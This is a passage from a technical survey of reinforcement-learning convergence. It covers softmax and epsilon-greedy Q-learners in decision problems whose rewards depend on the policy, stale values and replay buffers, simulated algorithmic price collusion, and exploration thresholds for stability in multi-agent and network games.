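Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners whose temperature falls slowly to zero never converge in this game. They could not prove it, but they plot five runs that they regard as support. The learner again uses average past rewards as its Q-values, and its temperature after t steps is 1/log t, which drops below 1.5 within the first few steps. The linear approximation supports the conjecture, since every cooling learner eventually reaches temperatures at which the only ratifiable policy repels it. But the approximation isn't a proof, because it holds the temperature fixed, replaces random rewards with their averages and describes only small deviations.

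### Which games have this instability

Earlier results on smoothed learning support the same conclusion. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) compares two similar versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the first, the payoff is 2 or 3 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, it is 1 for a win and −2 or −3 for a loss. Each game has a single equilibrium, which mixes all three actions. When members of a large population meet at random, most standard learning processes approach the equilibrium in the first game and move away from it in the second.

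Benaïm and colleagues also show that average behaviour can hide the cycle. If players give more weight to recent experience, their policies keep circling, but the long-run frequencies in the second game converge to about 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37. These are close to the equilibrium probabilities of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, so an observer who saw only the averages might conclude that play had settled. They think averages hid cycles in laboratory markets where average prices closely matched the equilibrium. Other researchers re-examined data from one such experiment and found clear cycles. A quantal response equilibrium cannot describe this behaviour because it assumes stable play.

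In *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004) study two players who learn separately, under a broad class of smoothed choice rules that includes softmax. They show that a mixed equilibrium is stable under all of these rules if and only if the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. Rescaling means multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding amounts that depend only on the other player's action. Almost every two-action game whose only equilibrium is mixed belongs to this class, so two separate learners can also settle in a game like Death in Damascus. They also point out that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the noise by it. Thresholds such as 0.26 and 1.5 are therefore in units of reward, and would double if all rewards doubled.

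A Hopf bifurcation occurs when the real part of a pair of complex eigenvalues becomes positive, and it often produces a stable limit cycle. Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, find such cycles under softmax choice in games with only three actions. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) interprets such thresholds as limits on learning. If players choose more precisely as they gain experience, then in some games the process no longer converges well once their precision passes a certain level.

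Two actions are enough for a cycle if the environment has a state that changes gradually with play, because that state adds the second dimension that a cycle needs. *The madness of people* (2023) studies a model of this type with softmax players. In one case, the policy settles at temperatures above about 0.18 and cycles at temperatures between about 0.13 and 0.18. Below 0.13 it appears to settle again, but on a different point, a tragedy of the commons. Lowering the temperature can therefore end a cycle as well as start one, but the policy may then settle on a poor outcome.

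### The Repellor Problem

Bell and colleagues could prove that softmax fails in an environment they designed for the purpose, the Repellor Problem. It has one state and three actions in a circle, so that the action after the third is the first. The expected reward of action i is

π(i+1) + 4 · 13³ · π(i) · (π(1) − 1/4)(π(2) − 1/4)(π(3) − 1/4)

where the second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The first term rewards an action when the next one in the circle is popular. It rules out every ratifiable policy except uniform play. The second term rewards an action for its own popularity and is large only near uniform play. It fades to zero as any probability approaches 1/4, so the environment is continuous.

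Uniform play is ratifiable because it gives all three actions the same reward, about 2.03. But if the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the rewards are about 2.051, 2.000 and 2.010. The action the policy already favours then has the highest reward, so the learner favours it more.

By Theorem 6 in their paper, the policy almost surely does not converge here if three conditions hold. The learner must try every action infinitely often and use the same step size for all actions. Its policy must also become infinitely steep, meaning that if the probabilities of two actions converge to positive values, the difference between those probabilities divided by the difference between the actions' Q-values must go to infinity. A softmax learner meets the last condition if its temperature falls to zero.

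The proof tracks the sum of the gaps between the Q-values. This sum would have to shrink to zero for the policy to converge to uniform play. Suppose the probabilities of the most and least likely actions differ by a small amount η. Near uniform play, each update adds at least αη to the sum on average and removes α times the current sum. Once the policy is steep enough, η is much larger than the gaps that produce it, so the sum grows on average. Because the rewards are random, the Q-values cannot stay exactly equal.

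The theorem depends on cooling, because uniform play attracts the policy when the temperature τ is fixed above about 1.53. The same linear approximation as before gives a real part of about 1.53/τ − 1, which is negative in that range. The example is artificial, but it shows that even when a continuous environment has exactly one ratifiable policy, a cooling softmax learner may never be able to settle on it.

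### How fast the temperature can fall

In many other environments, Bell and colleagues found that softmax learners do converge to ratifiable policies if their temperature falls slowly enough. They tested this on the variant of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. Its ratifiable mix of 2/3 Aleppo and 1/3 Damascus is easy to distinguish from the even mix that any softmax learner plays at high temperatures.

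A cooling softmax learner can settle on such a mixture even though it becomes greedy in the limit. To choose Aleppo with probability 2/3 at temperature τ, the learner needs a Q-value for Aleppo that exceeds its Q-value for Damascus by τ · ln 2, or about 0.69τ. This gap must shrink in proportion as the temperature falls. If the gap is too small, the traveller goes to Aleppo less often, which raises the reward there and lowers it in Damascus, so the gap widens again.

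In the experiment, the temperature at step n was n^(−c), so a larger c meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues ran 20,000 learners for every value of c that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for every multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as a success if the Q-value of Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. At the ratifiable mix, Aleppo is worth about 6.67, whereas a traveller who always goes there earns 5.

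Slow cooling succeeded reliably. The success rate has a kink at c = 0.5, so the researchers ran many more learners just above that value. They report that the kink appears consistently and is not an artefact, but they do not explain it.

The failures occur when the temperature falls so fast that the learner in effect stops exploring. Suppose that at step 400, after some bad luck, the Q-value of Damascus is 1 below that of Aleppo. With c = 0.3 the temperature is about 0.17, and the traveller still goes to Damascus about once in 400 days. With c = 0.5 the temperature is 0.05, and the chance of going to Damascus on a given day is about two in a billion. The traveller then stays in Aleppo and gets a reward of 5, although going to Damascus would now give 10. The learner can therefore stay at a policy that is only weakly ratifiable.

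Logarithmic cooling avoids this problem. With Q-values between 0 and 10 and a temperature of 10/ln n, the chance of trying each city at step n is at least 1/(n + 1). These chances add up to infinity, so the learner never stops trying both. But the temperature takes about 22,000 steps to fall to 1 and about 485 million to fall to 0.5. Bell and colleagues also note that convergence in their experiments was often slow for such simple problems.

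### What a high temperature costs

A designer can skip cooling and fix the temperature at a level where the policy settles. It settles on a quantal response equilibrium, which may differ from the ratifiable policy. In the original Death in Damascus the two are the same, because the even mix is the equilibrium at every temperature. In the variant, the difference between them grows as the temperature rises. The last column below gives the value that the step size must stay under if the learner updates both Q-values at every step.

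| Temperature | Probability of Aleppo | Policy's average reward | Limit on the step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.545 | 6.45 | none up to 1 |
| 1 | 0.631 | 6.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.662 | 6.67 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.666 | 6.67 | 0.006 |

The loss in reward is small here, and most of the gain from lowering the softmax temperature comes early. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the policy by less than half a percentage point but requires learning steps about ten times smaller.

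Softmax choice maximises the expected reward plus τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that is at most ln n for n actions. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, use this fact to treat a quantal response equilibrium as the Nash equilibrium of a game with an added entropy bonus. At any such equilibrium, therefore, no action can beat the policy's average reward by more than τ · ln n. With three actions and a temperature of 1.5, the bound is about 1.65. *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) also proves that every quantal response equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error that depends on the players' temperatures.

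In zero-sum games, a designer can make the error as small as required by fixing a low enough temperature, because Hussain and colleagues show that softmax learners with very small steps converge in these games at any positive temperature. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses the unique quantal response equilibrium as an intermediate target in this way. In other games, learners may need a temperature above some minimum to converge, and the minimum that Hussain and colleagues prove sufficient for any game rises with the number of players.

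However, a policy that is closer to ratifiable can earn less. In Newcomb's problem, a higher temperature makes the learner one-box more often. It earns about 6.34 at temperature 5 and would approach 7.5 at very high temperatures, while the ratifiable policy earns 5. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a temperature above 1.5 brings the learner to uniform play, which is exactly ratifiable but has the lowest average reward of any policy. The average reward is −9(pq + qs + sp), where p, q and s are the probabilities of the three actions, so a softmax learner that keeps cycling earns more than one that settles, just as the epsilon-greedy learner did. Hussain and colleagues observed a similar pattern in randomly generated games with five or seven players, where the total payoff tended to fall as higher temperatures made the learners more stable, though not in every game.

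## When some actions' values update more slowly than others

Most of the stability calculations for softmax learners assumed that the learner updates every Q-value at each step. Standard Q-learning updates only the value of the action it takes, so the values of rarely taken actions change slowly. With a step size of 0.01, a Q-value needs about 69 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed target. That takes about 140 steps if the policy chooses the action half the time, but 69,000 steps if it chooses the action once in a thousand. This delay does no lasting harm in a fixed environment, where the target doesn't move, but when the environment depends on the policy, the Q-value of a rarely taken action may reflect rewards that have since changed.

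### How the lag can help in Newcomb's problem

An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 that updates both Q-values at every step ends up favouring two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and earns 5.5 on average. A learner that updates only the action it takes can do much better.

If the learner's Q-values are accurate when it switches from one-boxing to two-boxing, the Q-value of two-boxing falls quickly from 14 towards 6, while the Q-value of one-boxing falls much more slowly from 9 towards 1. If the steps are small enough for chance to average out, the two values meet at about 7.8 and the learner goes back to one-boxing. The Q-value of two-boxing then climbs slowly towards 14 and overtakes the Q-value of one-boxing at about 8.7.

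From then on the learner slides along the boundary where the two values are equal, as the traveller does in Death in Damascus. But here it favours one-boxing about 83% of the time, and its average reward approaches 8.82. With ε = 0.01, it favours one-boxing 99% of the time, and its average reward rises to about 9.9.

These numbers follow from Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a predictor who samples the learner's policy puts the learner in the same position as a player facing a copy of itself. With only one learner, their assumption of identical Q-values isn't needed.

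The effect occurs only if ε is below about 0.146 and the initial Q-value for one-boxing is not too low. If the Q-values start at 3 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, the value for one-boxing declines towards 1 while the value for two-boxing stays near 6, so the learner never comes to prefer one-boxing. With larger steps, chance can also move the learner from one outcome to the other.

### Two million steps of cooperation

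Under softmax choice, the lag can last far longer, because the probability of an action has no lower limit. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two softmax Q-learners that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The step size is 0.01 and the temperature is 1. The learners don't remember earlier rounds, so there is only one state, but they discount future rewards.

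Goll and colleagues replace each random update with its average:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · π(a) · [ r(a) + γ · max_b Q(b) − Q(a) ]

Here r(a) is the mean reward of action a against the other learner's current policy. This model differs from earlier ones in the factor π(a). Each learner has two Q-values, so the model has four variables.

In one simulated run with γ = 0.8, the learners started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. After a few hundred steps they seemed to have converged on mutual cooperation, but after about two million steps cooperation collapsed. For a period, one learner defected almost all the time, and then the learners began to oscillate without end. The timing varies between runs because the learners choose at random, but the averaged model goes through the same phases on similar timescales.

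A rough calculation shows why cooperation can last so long. While both learners cooperate, the Q-value of cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. An accurate Q-value for defecting would be 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, which would lead the learners to abandon cooperation. But if the Q-value of defecting is still 3, a learner at temperature 1 defects only about once in 160,000 steps, and each defection raises that Q-value by only 0.14. It would take more than a million steps for the Q-value of defecting to catch up with that of cooperating.

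The length of this phase therefore depends on the initial Q-values. When Goll and colleagues set them to 25, the highest value any action could have, the long phase of cooperation did not occur. An inflated value falls as soon as the learner tries that action, so a learner that starts with inflated values tries both actions often.

### Why the discount factor decides whether the learners settle

The averaged model has a single resting point, at which both learners cooperate with probability 0.227. This is the game's quantal response equilibrium. It is the same for every discount factor γ, but whether the learners reach it depends on γ. A linear approximation around the resting point shows that, at temperature 1, it attracts the policies when γ is below about 0.75 and repels them when γ is higher. Above that threshold, a stable limit cycle surrounds the resting point. Two learners with exactly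 the same policy can still reach the resting point at γ = 0.8, but the slightest difference between their policies leads to the cycle.

In a game with one state and two actions, the discount factor affects a softmax policy only if the learner updates the two Q-values at different rates. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the term γ · max Q is the same for both. The policy depends only on the gap between the Q-values, and the term cancels out of that gap when the rates are equal.

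Suppose the other learner changes its behavior in a way that raises the reward of both actions by 1. With γ = 0.8, both Q-values should eventually rise by 5, which would leave the policy unchanged. But the Q-value of the more frequent action rises first. For a while that action looks better than it is, so the learner takes it even more often and updates the other one even less. At temperature 1, a temporary gap of 5 multiplies the odds of taking the more frequent action by about 150. A higher discount factor worsens the distortion by making these shared changes in Q-values larger.

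### The cycle step by step

Goll and colleagues explain the oscillation with a run in which all Q-values start near zero and the learners initially cooperate with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48.

1. Defecting pays more, so both learners cooperate less and less. The second one is slightly faster and soon defects almost always.
2. Against a constant defector, the first learner's Q-values approach 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. It therefore cooperates about 27% of the time.
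3. Against this partner, accurate Q-values for the second learner would be about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, and with these it would cooperate about a fifth of the time. But it hardly ever cooperates, so that Q-value lags far behind and the learner goes on defecting. This phase lasts for tens of thousands of steps.
4. The lagging Q-value finally catches up, and the second learner begins to cooperate. Both of the first learner's actions now pay more. The first learner defects more often than it cooperates, so its Q-value for defecting rises first, and its cooperation drops almost to zero.
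5. The second learner now faces a defector, so both of its actions lose value. Its Q-value for defecting falls first, because it still defects most of the time, and this makes cooperating look relatively good. It cooperates much more, and the two learners have swapped roles.

The process then repeats with a shorter period. Each learner always adapts to what the other was doing a while ago.

The averaged model can't predict when a particular run will leave one phase for the next, and the analysis covers only one game with two actions. Some evidence suggests that the instability is more general. *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective* (2026), a thesis on the same model, also reports it in learners that remember the previous round and estimate values for pairs of actions.

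### Why earlier models predicted convergence

Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts published an influential model of softmax Q-learners in 2003. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it predicts that the policies converge to the quantal response equilibrium within a few hundred steps, whatever the discount factor. Goll and colleagues explain that the derivation tacitly assumes each learner updates all its Q-values at every step. The dynamics then depend only on the gap between each learner's two Q-values, so two variables replace four and the discount factor drops out.

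*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) explicitly makes a similar assumption. The learner plays a very large number of rounds, M, with a fixed policy before changing it. It takes each action a about M · π(a) times, where π(a) is the action's probability, so even a rare action gets an update. The model is therefore a good description of a batch learner, which collects many rewards and then updates each Q-value with the average reward for its action. According to Goll and colleagues, such models match simulations if a batch has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not if it is smaller.

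Batches could also remove most of the lag for epsilon-greedy learners. Geng and colleagues note that the chance of a batch missing an action shrinks exponentially with the size of the batch, and that the discounted term then cancels from the gap. If the policy takes an action 5% of the time, about 60% of batches of 10 rounds will miss it, but only 0.6% of batches of 100 will. However, the learner adapts more slowly, because its policy stays fixed during each batch. Under softmax choice, the batches may also have to be very large. A learner that defects once in 160,000 steps would need batches of several hundred thousand rounds to include a defection reliably.

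### Scaling the step by the inverse of the probability

Another correction keeps the single updates but makes them larger for rare actions. Leslie and Collins used it in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005), and Kaisers and Tuyls developed it in 2010 under the name frequency-adjusted Q-learning. In their version, the learner replaces the step size α with

α · min(β/π(a), 1)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If an action's probability is at least β, the learner updates it with probability π(a) and a step size of αβ/π(a). The probability cancels, so on average all these actions learn at the same rate, αβ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner then behaves like the models that predict convergence. Goll and colleagues remark that Kaisers and Tuyls had noticed that the models did not fit Q-learning, and changed the algorithm to fit the model.

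The minimum in the formula keeps the steps from becoming too large. Without it, an action with probability 0.001 and α = 0.01 would get a step size of 10, and its Q-value would overshoot the target by nine times the original gap. But the limit also stops the correction from working for the rarest actions. With β = 0.01, an action with probability 0.00001 still learns 1,000 times more slowly than the common ones. A learner that already defects only once in 160,000 steps would get no help. A smaller β extends the correction to rarer actions but slows learning for all the others.

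Larger steps don't provide more data about a rare action. They give each of its few rewards more influence on the Q-value, so the estimate becomes noisier.

Updating every action's value at the same rate doesn't stop the environment from reacting to the policy. A softmax learner can still cycle in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, and in Newcomb's problem the learner loses the advantage that the lag accidentally gave it. Goll and colleagues call such adjustments symptomatic treatments, because each learner still faces an environment that changes as the others learn.

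### How replay buffers add stale data

In larger problems, a neural network usually estimates the Q-values, and the learner stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains repeatedly on random samples from it. This makes better use of the data and keeps the network from fitting only the latest experiences. But when the environment reacts to the policy, training on stored experiences makes the values of frequent actions lag too.

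Suppose the traveller in Death in Damascus learns from a buffer of 1,000 days. With ε = 0.1, the traveller favoured Damascus for the first 900 days and Aleppo for the last 100. Aleppo now gives an average reward of 1 and Damascus gives 9. But the buffer contains about 820 visits to Damascus, nearly all from when Death was usually there, and their average reward is about 1.1. The 180 visits to Aleppo average 5. A traveller who fits these averages would keep favouring Aleppo, even though the 90 visits there since the switch were enough to learn that it has become dangerous.

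Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined the problem in battles in the computer game StarCraft with three or five soldiers on each side. A separate Q-learner controlled each soldier on one team and treated its teammates as part of the environment. As the teammates learned, old experiences became misleading.

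In every setting, learners without a replay buffer did worse than learners that replayed all their past experience, however old. Once exploration had become rare, the learners without a buffer fitted their networks to the states that the greedy policy visited. When they did explore, they reached states whose Q-values they had not updated for a long time. So stale data did less harm here than too little variety in the data.

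Foerster and colleagues tried two remedies. The first weights each stored experience by the probability that the teammates would take their recorded actions now, divided by the probability when they took them. If that probability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.02, the weight is 0.04, and the experience has little effect on training. This helped only slightly, and only with networks that have no memory of earlier observations. As the teammates became nearly deterministic, most weights became tiny, and a few experiences dominated training.

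The second remedy adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, made up of the training iteration and exploration rate at the time. The network can then learn different Q-values for different stages of training instead of blending them. The fingerprint greatly improved the performance of networks without memory. Networks with memory gained less, and neither remedy helped them in the battles with three soldiers. These networks could already infer the stage of training from their observations, for example because teammates that move at random must be at an early stage.

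Computing the weights requires the teammates' action probabilities. A designer who trains the whole team can get these, but a car company doesn't know how likely other drivers are to cut in. A fingerprint requires only information about the learner's own training, so it is easier to use with agents the designer doesn't train. It can separate old data from new, but it can't be used to predict how the environment will react to a policy the learner hasn't tried.

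*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists other approaches. Some researchers keep only recent experiences, which makes the data less stale but also less varied. Others store all agents' experiences together and train every agent on the same periods, so that the partner behaviour each agent learns from matches the data its partners are learning from.

### Pricing software that learns to charge more

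Economists have studied these effects because companies increasingly let software set their prices. If independent programs learn to keep prices high, customers are harmed as they would be by a cartel, even though nobody agreed to fix prices. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) trace much of the recent concern to simulations by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In these simulations, Q-learners set prices for competing firms, with the previous prices as the state. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other responded with lower prices for a while, and then both returned to the higher level.

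In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Klein let two firms take turns setting prices instead. With few possible prices, the learners often arrived at a constant high price. With more prices to choose from, they increasingly ended up in cycles where the firms undercut each other until one raised its price sharply and the undercutting resumed. Unlike the cycles in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, these may continue after the policy has settled. A fixed policy can produce a price cycle if it takes the rival's last price as its state, e.g. "undercut the rival slightly unless the price is very low, in which case jump to the top".

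In *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing* (2024), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested whether it matters which actions' values the learner updates. If a firm updates only the value of the price it charged, its values for other prices lag behind. A firm that knows its demand curve can also calculate what each other price would have earned, and update all of them. When the learners gave no weight to future profits, updating all prices led to competitive pricing, while updating only the chosen one could lead to prices close to those of a monopoly. Those high prices did not come from learners punishing each other for price cuts, since that would require them to give weight to future profits.

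Banchio and Mantegazza's explanation of how this can happen resembles the one for Newcomb's problem. While both firms charge a high price, each learns that it pays well. Each occasionally tries other prices and finds that undercutting pays even better, so one firm starts to undercut and the other soon follows. Both then learn that the low price pays badly when everyone charges it. They now rarely try the high price, so its Q-value still reflects the time when both firms charged it, and both return to it at nearly the same time. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes the other side switch with the learner. The two pricing programs synchronize without a predictor, which Banchio and Mantegazza call "spontaneous coupling". They prove that if all Q-values update at the same speed, this coupling disappears and the learners avoid any price that is worse than another no matter what the rival charges.

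If coupling depends on switching together, it should weaken when firms change their prices at different times. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this with two firms that reprice at random moments. When one firm repriced, the other did so at the same moment with probability q. Learners with no memory of prices needed a high q to sustain high prices, as did learners that knew only the rival's average price since their own last change. Learners that could see the rival's current price charged high prices at nearly every value of q. Spontaneous coupling therefore seems less robust to staggered repricing than policies that respond to a rival's current price.

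Regulation partly determines the timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues see their results as an argument against such rules, although the evidence comes from simulated firms.

It is much less clear how far the simulations apply to real companies. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites evidence of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017, but higher margins alone don't show what kind of software the stations used or why it set higher prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes Q-learning as too slow to learn in real time in an actual market. A firm could train it in a simulation first, but the result would depend on how the simulated rivals behave.

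### Freezing is not the same as settling

Many of the pricing simulations reduce exploration over time and stop once the prices no longer change. By then the learner may have settled, meaning that its Q-values are accurate and more exploration would not change its policy. But the policy may instead have frozen because the learner stopped trying other actions, in which case the Q-values that would change it may be badly out of date.

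A common schedule explores with probability exp(−βt) at step t, where β is now the speed of the decay. However long the learner runs, it makes only about 1/β exploratory choices on average. If there are 15 possible prices and the state consists of both firms' last prices, the learner has 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. With β = 0.00001, it makes about 100,000 exploratory choices, or roughly 30 for each Q-value. Most of these come early, when the rival is also choosing almost at random. The theorems therefore guarantee at most that the learner's final policy is weakly ratifiable.

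Several economists think this accounts for much of the apparent collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. The paper itself shows that three kinds of policy can produce the high prices, and only two of them involve punishment and reward. The third, naive collusion, does nothing to deter undercutting, so a firm that tested a lower price for long enough would find it profitable. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, Epivent and Lambin found that the learners "punish" price increases as well as cuts, which is hard to explain if the reaction serves to protect a high price.

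The way exploration fades can also determine the outcome. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) analyses learners without memory that explore sufficiently and then stop experimenting. Whether they end up cooperating or defecting depends on the learning rate and the payoffs, and he derives an exact formula for the boundary between the two outcomes.

One test is to switch exploration back on and see whether the policy changes, but the test has to run for long enough. The softmax learners in Goll and colleagues' experiment never stopped exploring in principle, yet someone who watched them for a million steps would have concluded that they had learned to cooperate. Goll and colleagues recommend tracking all the Q-values as well as the policy, because a few may drift visibly while the policy still looks constant. Even that can fail if the learner takes an action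 so rarely that the action's Q-value doesn't move during the test. In a simulator, one could then force the learner to take that action and check whether its Q-value is accurate.

High prices or cooperation can arise without freezing. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) kept both ε and the step size constant, so their learners could not freeze. Two learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma and remembered the previous round. Each had 16 possible greedy policies, and the pair kept moving among the 256 combinations. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measured the share of time spent in each combination.

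Meylahn and Schäfer compared two resting points. In one, both learners always defect. In the other, both cooperate if they made the same choice in the previous round and defect otherwise. Random rewards can dislodge the learners from either, but this is less likely when the best action's Q-value leads by a wide margin. Meylahn and Schäfer used these margins to predict where the learners would spend more time, and the predictions scored 0.85 to 0.95 against their simulations on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. For some payoffs and discount factors, the learners spent most of their time cooperating, although they never stopped exploring and their policies never settled.

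## When the environment consists of other learners

When several Q-learners share an environment, each is part of what the others are learning. Whether they all settle depends partly on how much they explore and partly on the game, especially how closely the players' payoffs are aligned or opposed and how many others each player affects.

### Replicator dynamics with exploration

Suppose a softmax player in a one-state game chooses action a with probability π(a), and a earns a mean reward r(a) against the other players' current policies. With very small steps, the policy follows

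(dπ(a)/dt) / π(a) = [r(a) − r̄] − τ · [ln π(a) − Σ_b π(b) ln π(b)]

where r̄ is the player's average reward and one unit of time is τ/α updates. The first bracket is the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a type spreads if it does better than the population average. The second bracket lowers the probability of common actions and raises that of rare ones. The two effects cancel exactly at the game's quantal response equilibria.

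The equation follows from the softmax formula, which makes the difference between two Q-values equal to τ · ln(π(a)/π(b)). If both Q-values move towards their mean rewards at the same rate, this difference grows with r(a) − r(b) and shrinks in proportion to its own size. The growth gives the replicator term, and the shrinkage gives the exploration term.

The derivation therefore assumes that the values of all actions update together, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't do. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, justify this assumption by treating the agents as batch learners. The results below on convergence and chaos in one-state games also depend on it, so they may not hold for ordinary Q-learners, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

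### Zero-sum and potential games

In a two-player zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium, the replicator term alone makes the policies circle the equilibrium without getting closer. The exploration term pulls them inward, so they spiral in at any positive temperature. Hussain and colleagues extend this result to zero-sum network games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and all players' payoffs add up to zero.

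Potential games are the cooperative counterpart. In these games, a single function of everyone's policies, the potential, rises whenever a player changes its own policy in a way that raises its payoff. The coordination game is an example, since both players always receive the same reward. Softmax learners settle in potential games at any positive temperature because their updates all increase the same function, which is the potential adjusted for exploration. This function may have several peaks, in which case the starting point determines where the learners settle, but it has only one if the potential is concave.

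Zero-sum network games and games with a concave potential are both monotone, meaning that actions do not, on balance, become more rewarding as players adopt them. Formally, between any two sets of policies, the change in each action's probability times the change in its reward, summed over all actions and players, is never positive, possibly after giving the players different weights. Hussain and colleagues prove that softmax learners converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium in every monotone game at any positive temperature. Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors is not monotone, because rock becomes more rewarding when both players choose it more often.

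Real conflicts are rarely exactly zero-sum. *Beyond Strict Competition* shows that if the departure is small, the policies eventually stay close to a zero-sum game's equilibrium, even if they never settle. Let δ be the largest possible difference between what a player gains by changing its policy in the actual game and what it gains from the same change in a zero-sum network game. With N players and a lowest temperature of τ, the policies eventually stay within Nδ/τ of the zero-sum game's quantal response equilibrium in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two players, δ = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.02, which implies that no action's probability is off by more than 0.1. The guarantee weakens quickly as δ grows. At δ = 0.01, the same calculation allows errors of more than 0.3.

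### How much exploration is enough

Enough exploration makes softmax learners converge in any game. Hussain and colleagues prove that N players converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every player's temperature satisfies

τ > δ · (N − 1)

where δ is now the game's influence bound, the most that any action's reward can change when one other player switches actions. The exploration term discourages players from concentrating on an action, and above this temperature it outweighs any tendency of the game to reward them for doing so.

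A three-player game shows how conservative the bound is. The players sit in a ring and choose heads or tails, and each earns 1 for choosing differently from the player before it and 0 otherwise. Three players can't all succeed with only two actions, so under any deterministic policies at least one player would gain by switching. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability and earns 1/2 on average.

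Let h be a player's probability of heads and u = ln(h/(1 − h)) its log-odds, which is 0 at the even mix. Heads earns 1 − 2h′ more than tails, where h′ is the previous player's probability of heads. The log-odds therefore change at the rate

du/dt = 1 − 2h′ − τu ≈ −u′/2 − τu

where u′ is the previous player's log-odds and the approximation holds near the even mix. If the first player leans towards heads, the second starts to lean towards tails, the third towards heads, and the first then towards tails. The eigenvalues of this system show that such a disturbance grows at a rate of 1/4 − τ as it travels around the ring. The even mix thus attracts the policies if τ is above 0.25 and repels them if it is lower. The influence bound is 1, so the general guarantee requires a temperature above 2, eight times the local threshold.

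Exploring more than necessary also reduces reward. At a very low temperature the players cycle, but most of the time two of the three choose a different action from the previous player. The three earn about 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 at the equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues found the same conflict between stability and total payoff in simulations of a version where one kind of mismatch can give a higher reward than the other.

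### When the number of players stops mattering

The bound δ(N − 1) treats every player as if it interacted with every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace it with bounds that depend on who interacts with whom. Convergence to a unique quantal response equilibrium is guaranteed if every player's temperature satisfies any one of these conditions:

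- τ > δ · n, where δ and n are that player's own influence bound and number of neighbours.
- τ > ½ · σ · n_max, where n_max is the largest number of neighbours that any player has.
- τ > ½ · σ · ‖G‖₂, provided that every connected pair plays the same two-player game.

σ measures how far the interests of connected players coincide. It is the largest spectral norm, over all connected pairs, of the sum of one player's payoff matrix and the transpose of the other's. If every connected pair plays a zero-sum game, σ is 0 and any positive temperature is enough. G is the matrix with a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 for every other pair, and its spectral norm, ‖G‖₂, is never larger than n_max.

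In the three-player game, σ is 1 and each player has two neighbours, so the second condition lowers the required temperature from 2 to 1. The reduction is much greater in large, sparse networks. The table applies the second and third conditions to networks of 101 players with σ = 2.

| Network | Most neighbours | Bound from most neighbours | Bound from ‖G‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
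| Star, with one central player | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Everyone connected | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adding players to the ring does not change its bound. An earlier workshop paper, *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023), found in simulations that star networks needed less exploration than fully connected ones, and conjectured a bound based on ‖G‖₂. The 2024 paper proves that bound for identical pairwise games. In its simulations, the lowest temperature at which the learners converged stayed constant as rings grew, but rose linearly with the number of players in fully connected networks.

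Part of that rise occurs because a player's payoff in these games is the sum over its neighbours, so more neighbours also mean larger rewards. In a fully connected network, if each player received the average instead, σ would shrink as fast as the number of neighbours grew, and the bound would no longer increase. In practice, it therefore matters whether each additional participant makes the rewards larger or only reduces the influence of the others.

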